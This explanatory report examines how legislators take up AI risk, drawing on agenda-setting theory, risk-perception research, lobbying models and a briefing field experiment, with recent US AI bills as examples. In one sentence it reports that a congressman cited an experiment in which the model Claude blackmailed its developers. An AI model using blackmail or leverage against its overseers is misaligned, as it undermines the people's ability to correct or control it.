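# How legislators come to act on AI risk: persuasion, organised interests and public commitments

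## What does it mean for a legislator to take up a risk?

Artificial intelligence (AI) became a regular subject of lawmaking in the mid-2020s. Members of US state legislatures introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025, over twice as many as in 2024, according to a National Conference of State Legislatures count cited in the Cato Institute's *States Remain AI Regulatory Leader*. Members of Congress had introduced 145 AI bills by about February 2026 in the two-year session that began in January 2025, and one had passed, according to Legis1's *This Week in AI on Capitol Hill*. Some bills would regulate the industry and others would help it grow, as Bullis (2026) notes in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*.

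Many of these bills deal with harms that constituents already complain about. Others deal with dangers from frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), and most legislators cannot observe or check those dangers themselves. Agenda-setting is the process by which some problems get lawmakers' attention and others do not. Political scientists have studied it for decades, mostly in fields such as crime, energy and health.

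### The dangers that share the name "AI risk"

Misuse means that a person uses AI to do harm, for instance to break into computer networks or make a weapon. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it and they cannot stop or correct it. Human extinction is the worst outcome researchers warn of, usually in connection with superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all mental tasks. Legislators also hear about lost jobs, about chatbots and online services that harm children, and about data centres that compete with households for electricity, water and land.

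A legislator may take up any one of these risks and ignore the rest. Data centres are located in particular legislators' districts, and the parents of a harmed child can testify at a hearing, whereas concerns about loss of control and extinction rest largely on forecasts and laboratory findings. In December 2025 Congress enacted an annual defence bill with AI provisions and advanced measures on children's safety online, according to Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*. It did not enact general rules for frontier developers that month.

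Research on public attention supports the same conclusion. *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (Signé, 2026), a review of the agenda-setting literature for the Brookings Institution, describes a 2024 study in which the political scientist Schiff compared attention to AI on social media with attention in Congress. Policymakers followed the public's lead on AI's economic aspects. The public had no such influence when the subject was ethics, even though policymakers were paying more attention to ethics over the same period. We therefore cannot assume that a finding about legislators and jobs also applies to legislators and extinction.

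### From attention to law

Several steps lie between noticing a danger and legislating against it. The first is attention, which may be only one meeting or one question at a hearing. The next is belief, when the legislator comes to think that the danger is real and that the government is responsible for dealing with it. The legislator may then take a public position in a speech, a letter or a signed statement. Cosponsorship, which is formally adding one's name to another legislator's bill, ties that position to a particular text. The last steps are the vote and enactment, which in the United States requires passage by both chambers and normally the president's signature.

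Legislators do not always take these steps in order. One may cosponsor a bill as a favour to a colleague without having a view of the danger, while another may believe for years that the danger is real and not say so publicly. The steps also differ between systems. In the United Kingdom, ministers introduce most of the bills that become law and control most of the debating time. In the European Union, the Commission drafts legislation, and the Parliament and the member states' governments amend and adopt it. Individual members there have fewer ways to initiate legislation, though they can still press for it.

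The FRONTIER Act shows that a bill can be detailed and have sponsors from both parties without becoming law. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with five original cosponsors, including the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan. The bill would require frontier developers to have risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that vary by developer size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that the sponsors took the text out of a broader package, the Great American AI Act.

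By September the sponsors of AI bills were publicly asking for votes they could not schedule themselves. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their own bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). A day later Trahan and Representative Don Beyer led a bipartisan appeal to House leaders, which Trahan's office announced in *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026). Saxena (2026) found in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor.

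A legislator can notice a risk, believe it is real, speak about it and sponsor a bill, and the bill can still fail to become law because the majority's leaders decide what the House votes on. Sponsorship is also a poor guide to belief. Obernolte gave three reasons for the FRONTIER Act: protection from catastrophic risk, clear rules for developers, and American leadership in AI. The sponsors' summary added a fourth, avoiding a patchwork of state rules. A colleague could cosponsor the bill for any of these reasons without believing that AI could cause human extinction.

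Older data suggest that public concern about a problem is more weakly related to the passage of laws than to hearings or bills. One of the two papers in *Essays on Policy Dynamics* by Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006) compares what Americans called the nation's most important problem in Gallup polls with what the government did on the same topics, year by year, from the late 1940s to about 2000. The correlation, averaged over topics, was 0.32 for congressional hearings, 0.30 for bills introduced and 0.13 for statutes. The paper attributes the lower figure for statutes to institutional friction, since a hearing needs a willing committee chair, while a statute needs majorities in two chambers and the president's approval.

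The correlation varied widely by topic. On energy it was 0.76 for hearings and 0.38 for statutes, while on science and technology it was zero for hearings and slightly negative for statutes. Few people name science as the country's main problem, which may explain much of the result for that topic. The correlations also don't show that the public influenced Congress. Still, the researchers suspect that policymakers have more freedom on matters the public ranks low. If they are right, experts, companies and campaigners have more room to influence policy on a technical risk of low salience, meaning one that matters little to voters.

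### Kingdon's streams and the policy window

The political scientist John Kingdon gave the best-known account of how a subject reaches a government's agenda in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He described three largely independent streams. In the problem stream, conditions such as a rising accident rate compete for recognition as problems the government should fix. In the policy stream, specialists work out proposals, often long before anyone in power wants them. The politics stream consists of elections, shifts in the national mood and interest-group campaigns.

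Occasionally a policy window opens, a short period when a recognised problem, a ready proposal and favourable politics coincide. A crisis or a change of government may open it. Somebody still has to connect the three, and Kingdon called the people who spend their time and money on this policy entrepreneurs. Their work is largely to show that a solution they already favour fits a problem that has just drawn attention, as DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis explain in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*. Preparation matters a great deal on this view, because attention usually moves on before anyone could draft a bill from scratch.

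Kingdon's framework dealt mainly with how issues get onto the agenda and less with what happens next. Signé recounts that later scholars divided Kingdon's policy window into an agenda window, when a problem is matched with a proposal, and a decision window, when the proposal's fate depends on party numbers, veto powers and bargaining. Coalition-building skills matter most in the second. By the summer of 2026, the FRONTIER Act had reached the agenda and was waiting for a decision window.

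The framework's looseness is a weakness. DeLeo and colleagues collected 3,459 articles from 2014 to 2022 that cited it and found that only 334 explicitly applied it. They also quote an earlier review's complaint that scholars shared Kingdon's vocabulary but not his definitions. Once a law has passed, it is easy to say that a policy window must have been open. A useful test has to identify the window beforehand, and few studies have tried to do so.

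### Long stability and bursts of change

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones instead asked why the same institutions leave most policies almost untouched for years and then quickly overturn a few of them. Their punctuated-equilibrium theory attributes this pattern to limited attention. A government cannot debate everything at once, so it leaves most subjects to small communities of officials, committee members and interested firms, which adjust policy a little at a time. They use the term "policy monopoly" for cases where one interest dominates such a community and the public accepts a flattering picture of its work.

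Policy changes when people stop accepting that picture. American nuclear power policy was stable while people associated the industry with progress and expertise. Once opponents had linked it to danger and environmental damage, outsiders felt entitled to intervene and the monopoly began to collapse. Crime policy changed even faster. In the late 1960s, press coverage, public worry and congressional hearings on crime rose together. Congress passed the Omnibus Crime Control and Safe Streets Act in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. Baumgartner and colleagues decline to name a single cause, because each of the three trends reinforced the others.

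They tested the general claim on US budgets from 1947 to 2003, divided into sixty kinds of programme. If a government responded smoothly to many separate signals, its yearly percentage changes in spending should form a bell curve. The actual distribution has more tiny changes, fewer moderate ones and far more very large ones than a bell curve, a shape statisticians call leptokurtic. Researchers have found the same shape in British, French, German, Danish and Belgian budgets. It is stronger in laws and budgets than in hearings and bill introductions, which fits the idea that friction delays action until there is enough pressure to overcome it.

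On this theory, years of AI hearings without a statute are normal and are little guide to whether one is coming. The theory cannot predict which subject will change suddenly, or when, as Baumgartner and colleagues concede. It also suggests that campaigners who fail in one place will try another, and American states have acted while Congress has not. Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) counts 29 states that had enacted AI laws by the middle of that year.

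### Why a position is cheaper than a law

Kingdon, Baumgartner and Jones describe whole governments, while the political scientist David Mayhew, in *Congress* (1974), asked what an individual member gains from taking up an issue. Mayhew assumed that members want above all to be re-elected, and sorted what they do to win re-election into three activities: advertising their names, claiming credit for benefits, and taking positions. A position taker is "a speaker rather than a doer". Voters reward the statement itself, so the member does not have to achieve anything.

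Legislators find it hard to claim credit for a large law. Congress has 535 members, and few voters will believe that any one of them curbed inflation. A member can more easily claim credit for a dam in the district, or for a favour that a specialist audience can verify. In the 1960s, for example, the postal unions watched two committees closely and rewarded helpful members with money and volunteers. Credit for preventing a catastrophe would be hard to claim, because success would mean that something did not happen, and no voter could trace that to a particular member.

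Mayhew counted introducing a bill as position taking, on balance, and treated cosponsoring much the same way. In early 1973, 76 senators backed a measure to withhold trade concessions from the Soviet Union until it let Jews emigrate without heavy fees. One senator explained that signing offended nobody and that refusing might offend some voters at home. But taking a position can also hurt legislators at the polls. House Republicans who signed an early petition for Barry Goldwater, the party's losing presidential candidate in 1964, lost significantly more electoral support that year than colleagues who had not signed.

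Mayhew's argument is easy to over-apply, because almost anything a legislator does, even voting, can be taken for a gesture. Judging whether a legislator is sincere requires looking at acts that involve some sacrifice, such as defying party leaders or using scarce committee time on a bill that no donor wants.

### Five explanations of what moves legislators

Campaigners and scholars use five explanations for why a legislator moves from one step to the next, and each implies something the others do not.

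Persuasion means changing what a legislator believes or wants through information or argument, without offers or threats. If legislators act because they are persuaded, a briefing should change their conduct even if nothing changes among voters, donors and colleagues. It should also work in private, where there is no audience to please. Researchers can test this by randomly choosing which legislators receive the information.

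Organised interests and voters can change how legislators act without changing what they believe. Two legislators with identical beliefs about loss of control would act differently if one represented the employees of AI companies and the other a town fighting a data centre, and both would shift as an election approached. Scholars disagree over whether interest groups work by exchange, by argument or by giving free help to their allies. Mayhew retells a case from Senator Paul Douglas's memoirs. In 1937 a minimum-wage bill was stuck in a House committee, and supporters needed 218 signatures on a petition to force it to the floor. Two candidates who had campaigned on the bill then won Senate primaries in Florida and Alabama, and members rushed to sign. They had learned how voters would respond to the bill, though the arguments for a minimum wage had not improved.

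Others hope that public commitments will lead legislators to act. They reason that a legislator who has signed a statement about extinction will want to act consistently with it and will be embarrassed otherwise. If so, signers should later do more than equally convinced colleagues who never signed. This is hard to test because legislators who are already convinced are the most likely to sign, so a difference between signers and everyone else could reflect their earlier beliefs rather than the effect of signing. Mayhew's logic suggests instead that members get their reward when they sign and have no reason to go further.

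Legislators also take cues, adopting the position of a trusted colleague or their party instead of studying the issue. If cues dominate, members should take positions in clusters, soon after a leader or respected specialist does, whatever briefings they have had. Cues should have the most influence on votes. Highton and Rocca (2005), in *Beyond the Roll-Call Arena*, compared votes on abortion in the Congress of 1989–90 with positions members took elsewhere, where they were free to say nothing. Constituency opinion strongly influenced the optional statements, and party counted for more on the votes. A statement about AI signed by members of both parties may therefore be a poor guide to how they would vote once their leaders cared about the result.

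The last explanation is focusing events, which are sudden, visible events that draw attention to a problem. Such an event should move many legislators at once, regardless of their party, their district or whom they have met, and the effect should fade if nothing sustains it. According to Thomas Birkland's research on disasters, which Signé summarises, focusing events do not open policy windows by themselves. Much depends on whether the cause of the harm is clear and whether organised groups are ready to use the event.

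Different explanations can hold at different steps. *Influence of lobbying in EU policy process phases* (2025), a theoretical review of lobbying in the European Union, argues that groups with social aims do best in the early, public stages, while economic lobbies do best where direct contact with legislators matters. A burst of activity also doesn't show what caused it. The bipartisan appeals of September 2026 could reflect alarm at events, members' judgement of what voters wanted seven weeks before the midterm elections, or members following colleagues who had already spoken. They are also what Mayhew would expect from politicians who give up little by speaking.

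## How do legislators judge a technical danger they have never experienced?

A legislator who worries about flooding can visit a town that flooded last year. Until the incidents of 2026, legislators had no comparable case of lost control over an AI system to examine, and knew of the danger mainly from reports, testimony and briefings. Psychologists have compared how people respond to risks they have read about and risks they have experienced, but mostly by studying students, farmers and the general public. Only a few studies have tested politicians.

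### Risks people live with and risks they read about

Weber (2006), in *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk*, asked why climate change alarmed citizens and governments so little. Weber argued that people act on a risk when they feel worried, and that personal exposure to harm worries them more reliably than a statistical summary does.

In one experiment, participants chose between two decks of cards. Every card in the first deck paid $9. In the second, 45 cards paid $10 and five paid nothing, so the average was also $9. Some participants drew sample cards from both decks until they knew which they preferred, and 24% of them chose the certain $9. Among those who saw charts of the payoffs instead, 72% did. People who had sampled the cards gave little weight to the ones that paid nothing, which they had rarely drawn.

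Experience made people more cautious when the rare card was a prize. Offered a certain $1 or a one-in-ten chance of $10, 68% of those who sampled took the certain dollar, compared with 40% of those who saw the charts. Sampling led people to discount rare outcomes, good or bad. Weber explains this by the extra weight people give to recent outcomes. A rare event has usually not happened lately, so people give it too little weight, but just after it happens they give it too much.

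Hertwig and Wulff (2021), in *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk*, put the average gap between choices based on description and choices based on experience at 13.3 percentage points for events with a probability of 5% or less. In their medical example, two children in 10,000 have a fever-related seizure after the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, at the lower published estimate. A doctor would have to give 3,466 injections to have an even chance of seeing a case. Most doctors therefore have no memory of the harm, while a parent who has just read about it may be preoccupied with it.

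People who only read about a small, stated risk tend to give it too much weight. They neglect it when they also have a long run of safe experience. Nearly 800,000 people live in the most dangerous zone around Mount Vesuvius, which last erupted in 1944. Hertwig and Wulff model the residents' calm with Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance that tomorrow will be safe as (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) after *n* safe days. After 20 years this is above 0.999. The rule assumes that every day carries the same risk, which is a poor assumption for a technology whose next version may be able to do things the current one cannot.

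Legislators have now heard warnings of catastrophe from AI and have also used chatbots themselves, mostly without harm. In the research that Hertwig and Wulff review, experience often outweighs warnings when people have both, and a warning has more effect before people have had a series of safe experiences than after. Legislators who have used chatbots for years may therefore be harder to alarm than they would have been in 2022. But Hertwig and Wulff also say that this research does not cover risks for which people have neither experience nor valid probabilities. Extinction caused by superintelligence is close to that case, since nobody can derive its probability from past frequencies.

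The psychologist Paul Slovic's work gives some reason to expect more alarm. He mapped 81 hazards by the qualities people saw in them and found two main dimensions, which Weber describes. "Dread" is high for hazards that seem uncontrollable and catastrophic, such as nuclear reactor accidents. "Unknown" is high for those that are new, poorly understood or hard to detect, such as DNA technology in its early years. Loss of control over a superintelligent system would probably score high on both, while a chatbot that drafts letters would score low. A legislator's reaction to "AI risk" may depend on which of these two examples comes to mind.

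People also seem to have a limited capacity for worry. When Argentine farmers in one study received a forecast of bad weather, they worried more about the climate and less about politics, although the political risk had not changed. Weber also found that farmers concerned about global warming usually took one protective step and then stopped, as if that step had dealt with the worry. Legislators might behave the same way after holding a hearing or passing a narrow bill, but Weber's evidence does not come from legislators.

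### Politicians in the same experiments

In *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017) gave decision tasks to serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel and found them at least as prone to common errors as other people. The wording of a choice strongly affected the risks they would take. They also favoured whichever policy the researchers presented as the status quo, and they were more inclined than non-politicians to persist with a failing course after investing in it. A preference for the status quo would make legislators less likely to adopt rules for frontier AI in a country that has none.

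Vivid stories affect politicians too. In *The Influence of Episodic Information on Political Elites*, Cruz (2025) surveyed about 300 local, regional and national elected officials in Chile. One group read that a patient called Jorge had a terrible time at a public hospital where about 1% of users complained. The other read that Jorge was delighted with a hospital where about 20% complained. On a scale from 1 to 10, the first group rated the hospital 4.3 on average and the second 6.8. The officials followed the story over the statistic about as strongly as a sample of 1,325 Chilean citizens did.

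Later in the survey, they also remembered a story somewhat better than a percentage (0.79 against 0.59 on a two-point scale). In a third test, telling a news story through one person's experience did not make officials significantly more likely to choose it. Only about 13% of the officials Cruz contacted took part. The hospital result may also understate how much they cared about numbers, because dissatisfaction with treatment was about 17% in official surveys, so 20% may not have struck them as bad.

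Legislators use stories to persuade one another. At a House hearing in June 2025, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi held up two posters (transcript, US Congress 2025). One showed a woman who had lost her speech to a stroke and could speak again with the help of AI. The other showed a teenager telling a therapy chatbot about getting rid of his parents so that he and the chatbot could be together. Stories about loss of control are rarer, but Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* reported that Representative Neal Dunn raised one at the same hearing, an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude blackmailed its developers.

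The best evidence on how personal experience affects legislators comes from hurricanes. Gagliarducci, Paserman and Patacchini (2019), in *Hurricanes, Climate Change Policies and Electoral Accountability*, matched federal disaster declarations to the bills that US House members sponsored or cosponsored between 1989 and 2014, and identified 868 meant to limit climate change. Because a hurricane's path is close to random, they could compare the same district in years with and without one. Members supported more of these bills in the year after a hurricane hit their own district, and the increase lasted. Members from states next to the storm's path did not change their behaviour, although they presumably saw the same news.

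Gagliarducci and colleagues found little sign that campaign contributions from environmental groups or favours between legislators explained the increase in support for climate bills after hurricanes. Members who backed these bills after a hurricane lost votes at the next election, so they were probably not following their voters. The researchers concluded that the storms had changed members' beliefs. But most of the added support came from experienced members, those in safe seats and those with strong environmental records. Similarly, *Hurricanes do little to move Republicans on climate* (Dumain, 2024) reported that most congressional Republicans did not change their position after two major storms hit the same region within weeks. Direct experience seems to strengthen concern in legislators who are already inclined to it and who can risk losing votes.

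### How well politicians judge evidence

Legislators who have never experienced a danger have to rely on evidence that others have gathered. *Can Politicians Discriminate Between Good and Bad Evidence?* reports three experiments with 3,500 mayors and councillors in six Western democracies. They tested whether the politicians gave less weight to studies with common flaws: a sample made up of whoever was easy to reach, an imprecise estimate, or a correlation that might not reflect cause and effect. On average they did, but a majority still treated unreliable evidence as informative. Politicians in more professionalised posts did no better than the rest.

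Local politicians who recognised that a study was weak were sometimes still persuaded by it. When the reported effect was large, good and bad evidence persuaded them equally. Warnings of extinction and promises of enormous economic growth both describe very large effects, so either might persuade a legislator even if the evidence for it is weak. This extrapolates from how local politicians judged studies to how legislators might judge forecasts.

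Other studies have mixed results. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, found that Brazilian mayors would pay to learn the results of research and valued studies with larger samples more. Danish politicians who already held firm views held to them more strongly as researchers gave them more evidence, according to Good Authority's *Politicians reject evidence that conflicts with their beliefs*. About 1,000 Danish citizens reacted in roughly the same way. By contrast, Bergan, Amakoh and Carnahan, in *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases?*, concluded that the quality of evidence mattered more to officials than ideology did. Legislators may be easier to persuade with evidence about AI risk while parties have no settled position on it, because fewer legislators have a view to defend.

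A two-hour course on using evidence raised local politicians' statistical literacy and the amount they would pay for evidence, according to *How to Increase Demand for Evidence in Policymaking* (Pereira and Zelizer, 2026). The study recruited 150 politicians in Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, who signed up for a date without knowing which of two courses they would get. A random draw determined whether they took the evidence course or an equally long one on citizens' assemblies. Political constraints still affected how they used evidence, and people who volunteer for a course are probably keener to learn than their colleagues.

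### What officials have said about AI

The largest survey of American officials on AI covered only local government. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) analysed answers from 524 elected officials in 2022 and a separate sample of 504 in May and June 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two rounds, in November 2022. The officials served counties, towns and townships with more than 1,000 residents.

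| Local officials who agreed that government should regulate AI | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 56% | 74% |
| Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| Republicans | 43% | 68% |

They also became more pessimistic. In 2022, 37% expected AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be good and 35% expected it to be bad. A year later, 22% expected it to be good and 55% expected it to be bad. Hatz and colleagues cannot rule out causes other than ChatGPT, and they could not track changes in individuals' views because they surveyed different people in each round. Still, few other causes would explain so large a shift in both parties within a year.

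Just over half of the officials felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, while 30% felt adequately informed. Many therefore supported regulation without feeling that they understood the subject. Democrats and Republicans had similar expectations about most harms and benefits but disagreed more about policy. The officials worried most about surveillance, which 83% expected to increase, and misinformation, which 69% expected to increase. The reported results do not cover loss of control or extinction, and the opinions they record are more than three years old. There is little comparable data on state or national legislators, though one survey covered 129 state legislators.

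*What Washington Says About AGI* (January 2026), a blog post about an amateur project, gives the broadest picture of Congress's views. The project used one language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to search the web for every member's public statements on AI. It then used a second model, GPT-4o, to score how seriously each member took artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can match people across most mental tasks), how much they worried about a threat to humanity's survival, and how far they focused on competition with China.

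The author judged that about 20 members, under 4% of Congress, took AGI seriously. The author searched for but found no substantial quotes about AI from another 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress. Taking AGI seriously did not follow party lines. Most of the members who worried most about human survival were Democrats, and the most conservative members were more likely than the most progressive ones to treat AI purely as a race with China.

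The scan is useful for its breadth, but its author calls the scores noisy and checked only some of them by hand. No human readers scored the same members independently, so we cannot tell how often the model would agree with a careful person. Some members are on the list of 20 on weak evidence. One had called AI among the century's most consequential technologies, which many people who doubt that AGI is near would also say. Another had recorded a podcast in 2023 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for warning that AI could kill everyone.

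The method also measures speech rather than belief. A member who sits on a technology committee has more occasions to talk about AI than one who works on farming, and a search may miss what either says locally. If Mayhew is right that members take positions because voters reward them, a member may be silent only because no voter has asked. The June 2025 hearing shows how much the occasion affects what members say. Members of both parties asked about automated AI research, safety testing and states losing control of their systems, Transformer reported. The South Dakota Republican Dusty Johnson told colleagues that anybody who felt no urgency was "not paying attention". But a committee on China held the hearing, and much of the discussion was about beating China.

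### Staff, time and everyday chatbots

The British evidence comes from *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez's notes on meetings with parliamentarians between late 2024 and May 2025 on behalf of ControlAI, which campaigns on extinction risk from AI. Just over a third were members of the House of Commons (MPs), a similar share sat in the House of Lords, and the rest came from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. García Martínez estimates that 80–85% were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from occasionally using a chatbot for a task such as drafting a speech.

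An MP typically had three to five staff, many of them busy with constituents' problems, and some members of the Lords had none. Few offices could spare anyone to study AI. Members and staff often judged AI by the tools they had tried, and one staffer said ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes". Others relied on what they knew of companies, and one parliamentarian assumed that a firm's board would stop any system that posed an unacceptable risk.

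These are one campaign's impressions, and nobody tested what the parliamentarians knew. Those who accept such a meeting may be more curious than their colleagues, which would mean that familiarity was even lower overall. A campaign that offers briefings also has an interest in finding that legislators need them. But the staffing figures do not depend on the campaign's view of AI, and they help explain why few members had read much about the subject.

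Casual use of AI has since become routine in the United States. The House bought 6,000 licences for Microsoft Copilot in 2025, and about half were in use by August 2026, according to The Washington Post's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026). One subcommittee used AI to suggest witnesses for a hearing and to help write the questions. Senator Tommy Tuberville of Alabama talks to ChatGPT on long drives and compares it to talking with an expert. In South Dakota, where state legislators have no full-time staff, Senator Amber Hulse uses AI for policy research, speeches and drafting bills.

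The chicken-recipe view is harder to hold for someone who relies on a chatbot to draft legislation. Regular use might make forecasts of very capable AI more believable. But it also gives legislators more safe experience with AI, which, on Hertwig and Wulff's account, tends to weaken the effect of warnings. The interviews cover how members and staff use AI, but not whether using it has made them more or less worried.

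### Does technical training explain concern?

*What Washington Says About AGI* argues that the members of Congress who understand AI are the ones who fear it. Its evidence is three Democratic representatives who have spoken publicly about catastrophic danger from AI. Bill Foster of Illinois is a physicist who worked in the 1990s with neural networks, the technique behind today's AI. Ted Lieu of California has a computer science degree from Stanford. Don Beyer of Virginia was studying for a master's degree in machine learning at 75.

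These three cases cannot show that technical training causes worry, because all were chosen from among worried members. The scan did not count how many unworried members have similar training, so the two groups cannot be compared. Its list of worried members also includes Bernie Sanders, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who have no technical degrees. Beyer may have enrolled because AI already interested or troubled him. Party could also explain part of the pattern, since all three members with training are Democrats, as are most of the members who worry most about survival.

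Research on other dangers links expertise to both lower and higher concern. Technical experts thought nuclear power much less dangerous than the public did, which Weber attributes to familiarity, whereas climate scientists worry more about warming than most people do. A better test would record every member's education without regard to their views, then compare their levels of concern, ideally before and after any training. Few members have studied computing, so even that comparison would be imprecise.

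Technical training also does not settle what a worried legislator should do. Jay Obernolte, the Republican sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, has a master's degree in artificial intelligence. While chairing the House AI Task Force, he called licences for frontier AI the wrong path and said more lawmakers were questioning whether advanced models were so dangerous, according to *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*. Lieu, the task force's co-chair, has said that AI could literally destroy the world, but he told the same reporters that being scared of frontier models was not enough: "I would need something beyond that to do legislation." He wanted to know which specific harm a law would prevent.

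## Does giving legislators information change what they do?

Ted Lieu wants to know which harm a law would prevent, but the people who offer legislators information usually want something from them. Companies, campaigns and trade associations brief members in the hope of winning a vote or changing a bill. Economists have worked out when a decision-maker should believe such advice. More recently, political scientists have tested the effect of such advice in real legislatures by randomly choosing which members receive a briefing.

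### Advice from someone with a stake

The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel set out the basic theory of "cheap talk" in 1982. An adviser knows something that a decision-maker does not know and cannot check, and the adviser faces no direct penalty for misreporting it. Suppose the right strictness for a law is a number between 0 and 1, every value is equally likely, and the adviser always wants the law to be 0.1 stricter than the legislator does. The adviser knows the right number but cannot credibly report it exactly. A legislator who knew about the bias would subtract 0.1 from whatever the adviser said, the adviser would add more to compensate, and the reports would soon mean nothing.

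A vaguer message can still be honest. In this example, the adviser can truthfully say whether the right number is above or below 0.3, but nothing more precise. The legislator then chooses the midpoint of that range, which is 0.15 for "below" and 0.65 for "above". If the right number is exactly 0.3, the adviser would like 0.4, which is equally far from both choices, so the adviser gains nothing by lying. Once the bias reaches 0.25, even this message stops being believable and a sensible legislator ignores the adviser.

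David Austen-Smith and other theorists applied these ideas to legislatures and lobbying. *Legislating while Learning* (Zelizer 2018) summarises the main prediction, that information passes most easily between people who want similar things. The models also imply that legislators should trust a group with mixed views, such as a bipartisan committee, more than one whose members share an extreme view.

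A made-up example shows how much an adviser's motives matter. A legislator thinks there is a 10% chance that a law is needed. A neutral adviser says "needed" 90% of the time when the law is needed and 20% of the time when it is not. In 1,000 such cases, the law would be needed in 100. The adviser would say "needed" in 90 of those and in 180 of the other 900. The adviser would therefore be right in 90 of the 270 cases where the legislator hears "needed", so hearing it should raise the legislator's belief to 33%.

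Now suppose the adviser is a lobbyist whose client wants the law. The lobbyist says the law is needed in 95% of cases where it is and in 90% of cases where it is not. In 1,000 cases, the legislator would hear that the law is needed 905 times, and this would be true 95 times. The legislator's belief should therefore rise only to 10.5%. The lobbyist may be sincere and well informed, but would probably have said the same thing if the law were not needed. If the lobbyist admitted that the law was not needed, the legislator's belief should fall by about half, to 5.3%, because lobbyists rarely argue against their own clients.

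### Warnings from inside AI companies

Employees of AI companies see things about frontier models that legislators cannot, and some have warned publicly that the technology is dangerous. How much weight legislators should give such a warning depends mostly on how often employees would give it if there were no danger. Suppose employees could lose their jobs or company shares by speaking out, so they would warn half the time if the danger were real and only 5% of the time if it were not. A legislator who thought there was a 10% chance that the danger was real should then raise that estimate to 53% after hearing a warning.

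Sceptics call these warnings hype. A product that might threaten humanity sounds valuable to investors, and a company that presents itself as the responsible developer may hope for rules that suit it. If such motives led employees to warn 40% of the time when there was no danger, the same warning should raise the legislator's belief that the danger is real to only 12%.

| Adviser (illustrative figures, starting belief 10%) | Warns if the need or danger is real | Warns if it is not | Belief after a warning | Belief after no warning |
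|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral adviser | 90% | 20% | 33% | 1.4% |
| Lobbyist for the law | 95% | 90% | 10.5% | 5.3% |
| AI employee who pays a price for warning | 50% | 5% | 53% | 5.5% |
| AI employee with a reason to hype | 50% | 40% | 12% | 8.5% |

Nobody has measured the true rates for AI employees, so a legislator cannot use the table to decide what to believe. The table does show that hype is a reason to disregard a warning, but not evidence that the danger is absent. If employees would warn equally often whether or not there was a danger, the warning would leave the legislator's belief at 10%.

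The charge of marketing also fits some warnings better than others. An executive who calls a new model frighteningly capable is also advertising it. An employee who resigns to criticise the company, or who asks for rules that would delay its products, is harder to accuse of marketing. But sincere employees can overestimate the danger and give warnings when there is none, which makes warnings less informative to legislators just as hype does.

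Many weak warnings can add up to a strong one, but only if they are independent. At the rates in the table's last row, ten independent warnings would raise the legislator's belief to about 51%. Colleagues who share a social circle and a reading list have probably not reached their views independently, so ten signatures from one company would raise the legislator's belief by less.

*The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) points out that a lobbyist's information may have more influence if legislators can verify it or expect to deal with the lobbyist again. If a government laboratory can repeat a test of an AI model, legislators do not have to guess at the motives of the person who reports the result or rely on that person's reputation. Forecasts about models that do not yet exist cannot be checked this way.

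### Briefings from a legislative staffer

The clearest evidence that information can change legislators' conduct comes from a field experiment, a study that randomly assigns people in their normal setting to a treatment or comparison group. Zelizer (2018) published it as *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?*, and the dissertation gives a fuller account. The experiment took place in the lower house of an American state legislature with part-time members and few staff. None of the state's 579 registered lobbyists represented veterans, and the legislature had abolished its committee on veterans' affairs a few years earlier. After that, the share of veterans bills that the median House member cosponsored fell from 12.5% to 4.7%, which suggests that members had relied on the committee for information.

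Zelizer worked as an intern for the Veterans Caucus, a bipartisan group of legislators, and offered 76 members one-to-one briefings. Each member's briefings covered four bills, drawn at random from 16 veterans bills, and explained the current law, the problem, the proposed change and its cost. One bill, for example, would have let students on a public scholarship take military training courses without using up their limit on credits, at a cost of more than $200,000 a year. Zelizer told members that the caucus had not endorsed the bills, and did not discuss what voters, other politicians or interest groups wanted.

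All 76 members agreed to a briefing, and Zelizer briefed 74 of them in person. Each member heard about some bills and not others, so Zelizer could compare how the same member acted on the two sets of bills.

| | Member–bill pairs | Cosponsored | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member briefed on the bill | 304 | 41 | 13.5% |
| Member not briefed on the bill | 912 | 74 | 8.1% |

The difference was 5.4 percentage points, or 5.0 after adjusting for differences between members and between bills. Zelizer accurately describes this as a 60% increase over the baseline, but that makes the effect sound larger than it was. Even after a briefing, members did not cosponsor in more than 86% of cases.

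The briefings probably did more than remind members that the bills existed. Zelizer found an effect of 5.8 points for bills that reached the House floor, which members would have known about anyway, and 5.2 points for bills that did not. The briefings also seem to have done more than prompt known friends of veterans to sign, because members who had cosponsored many veterans bills in the past did not respond more strongly than others.

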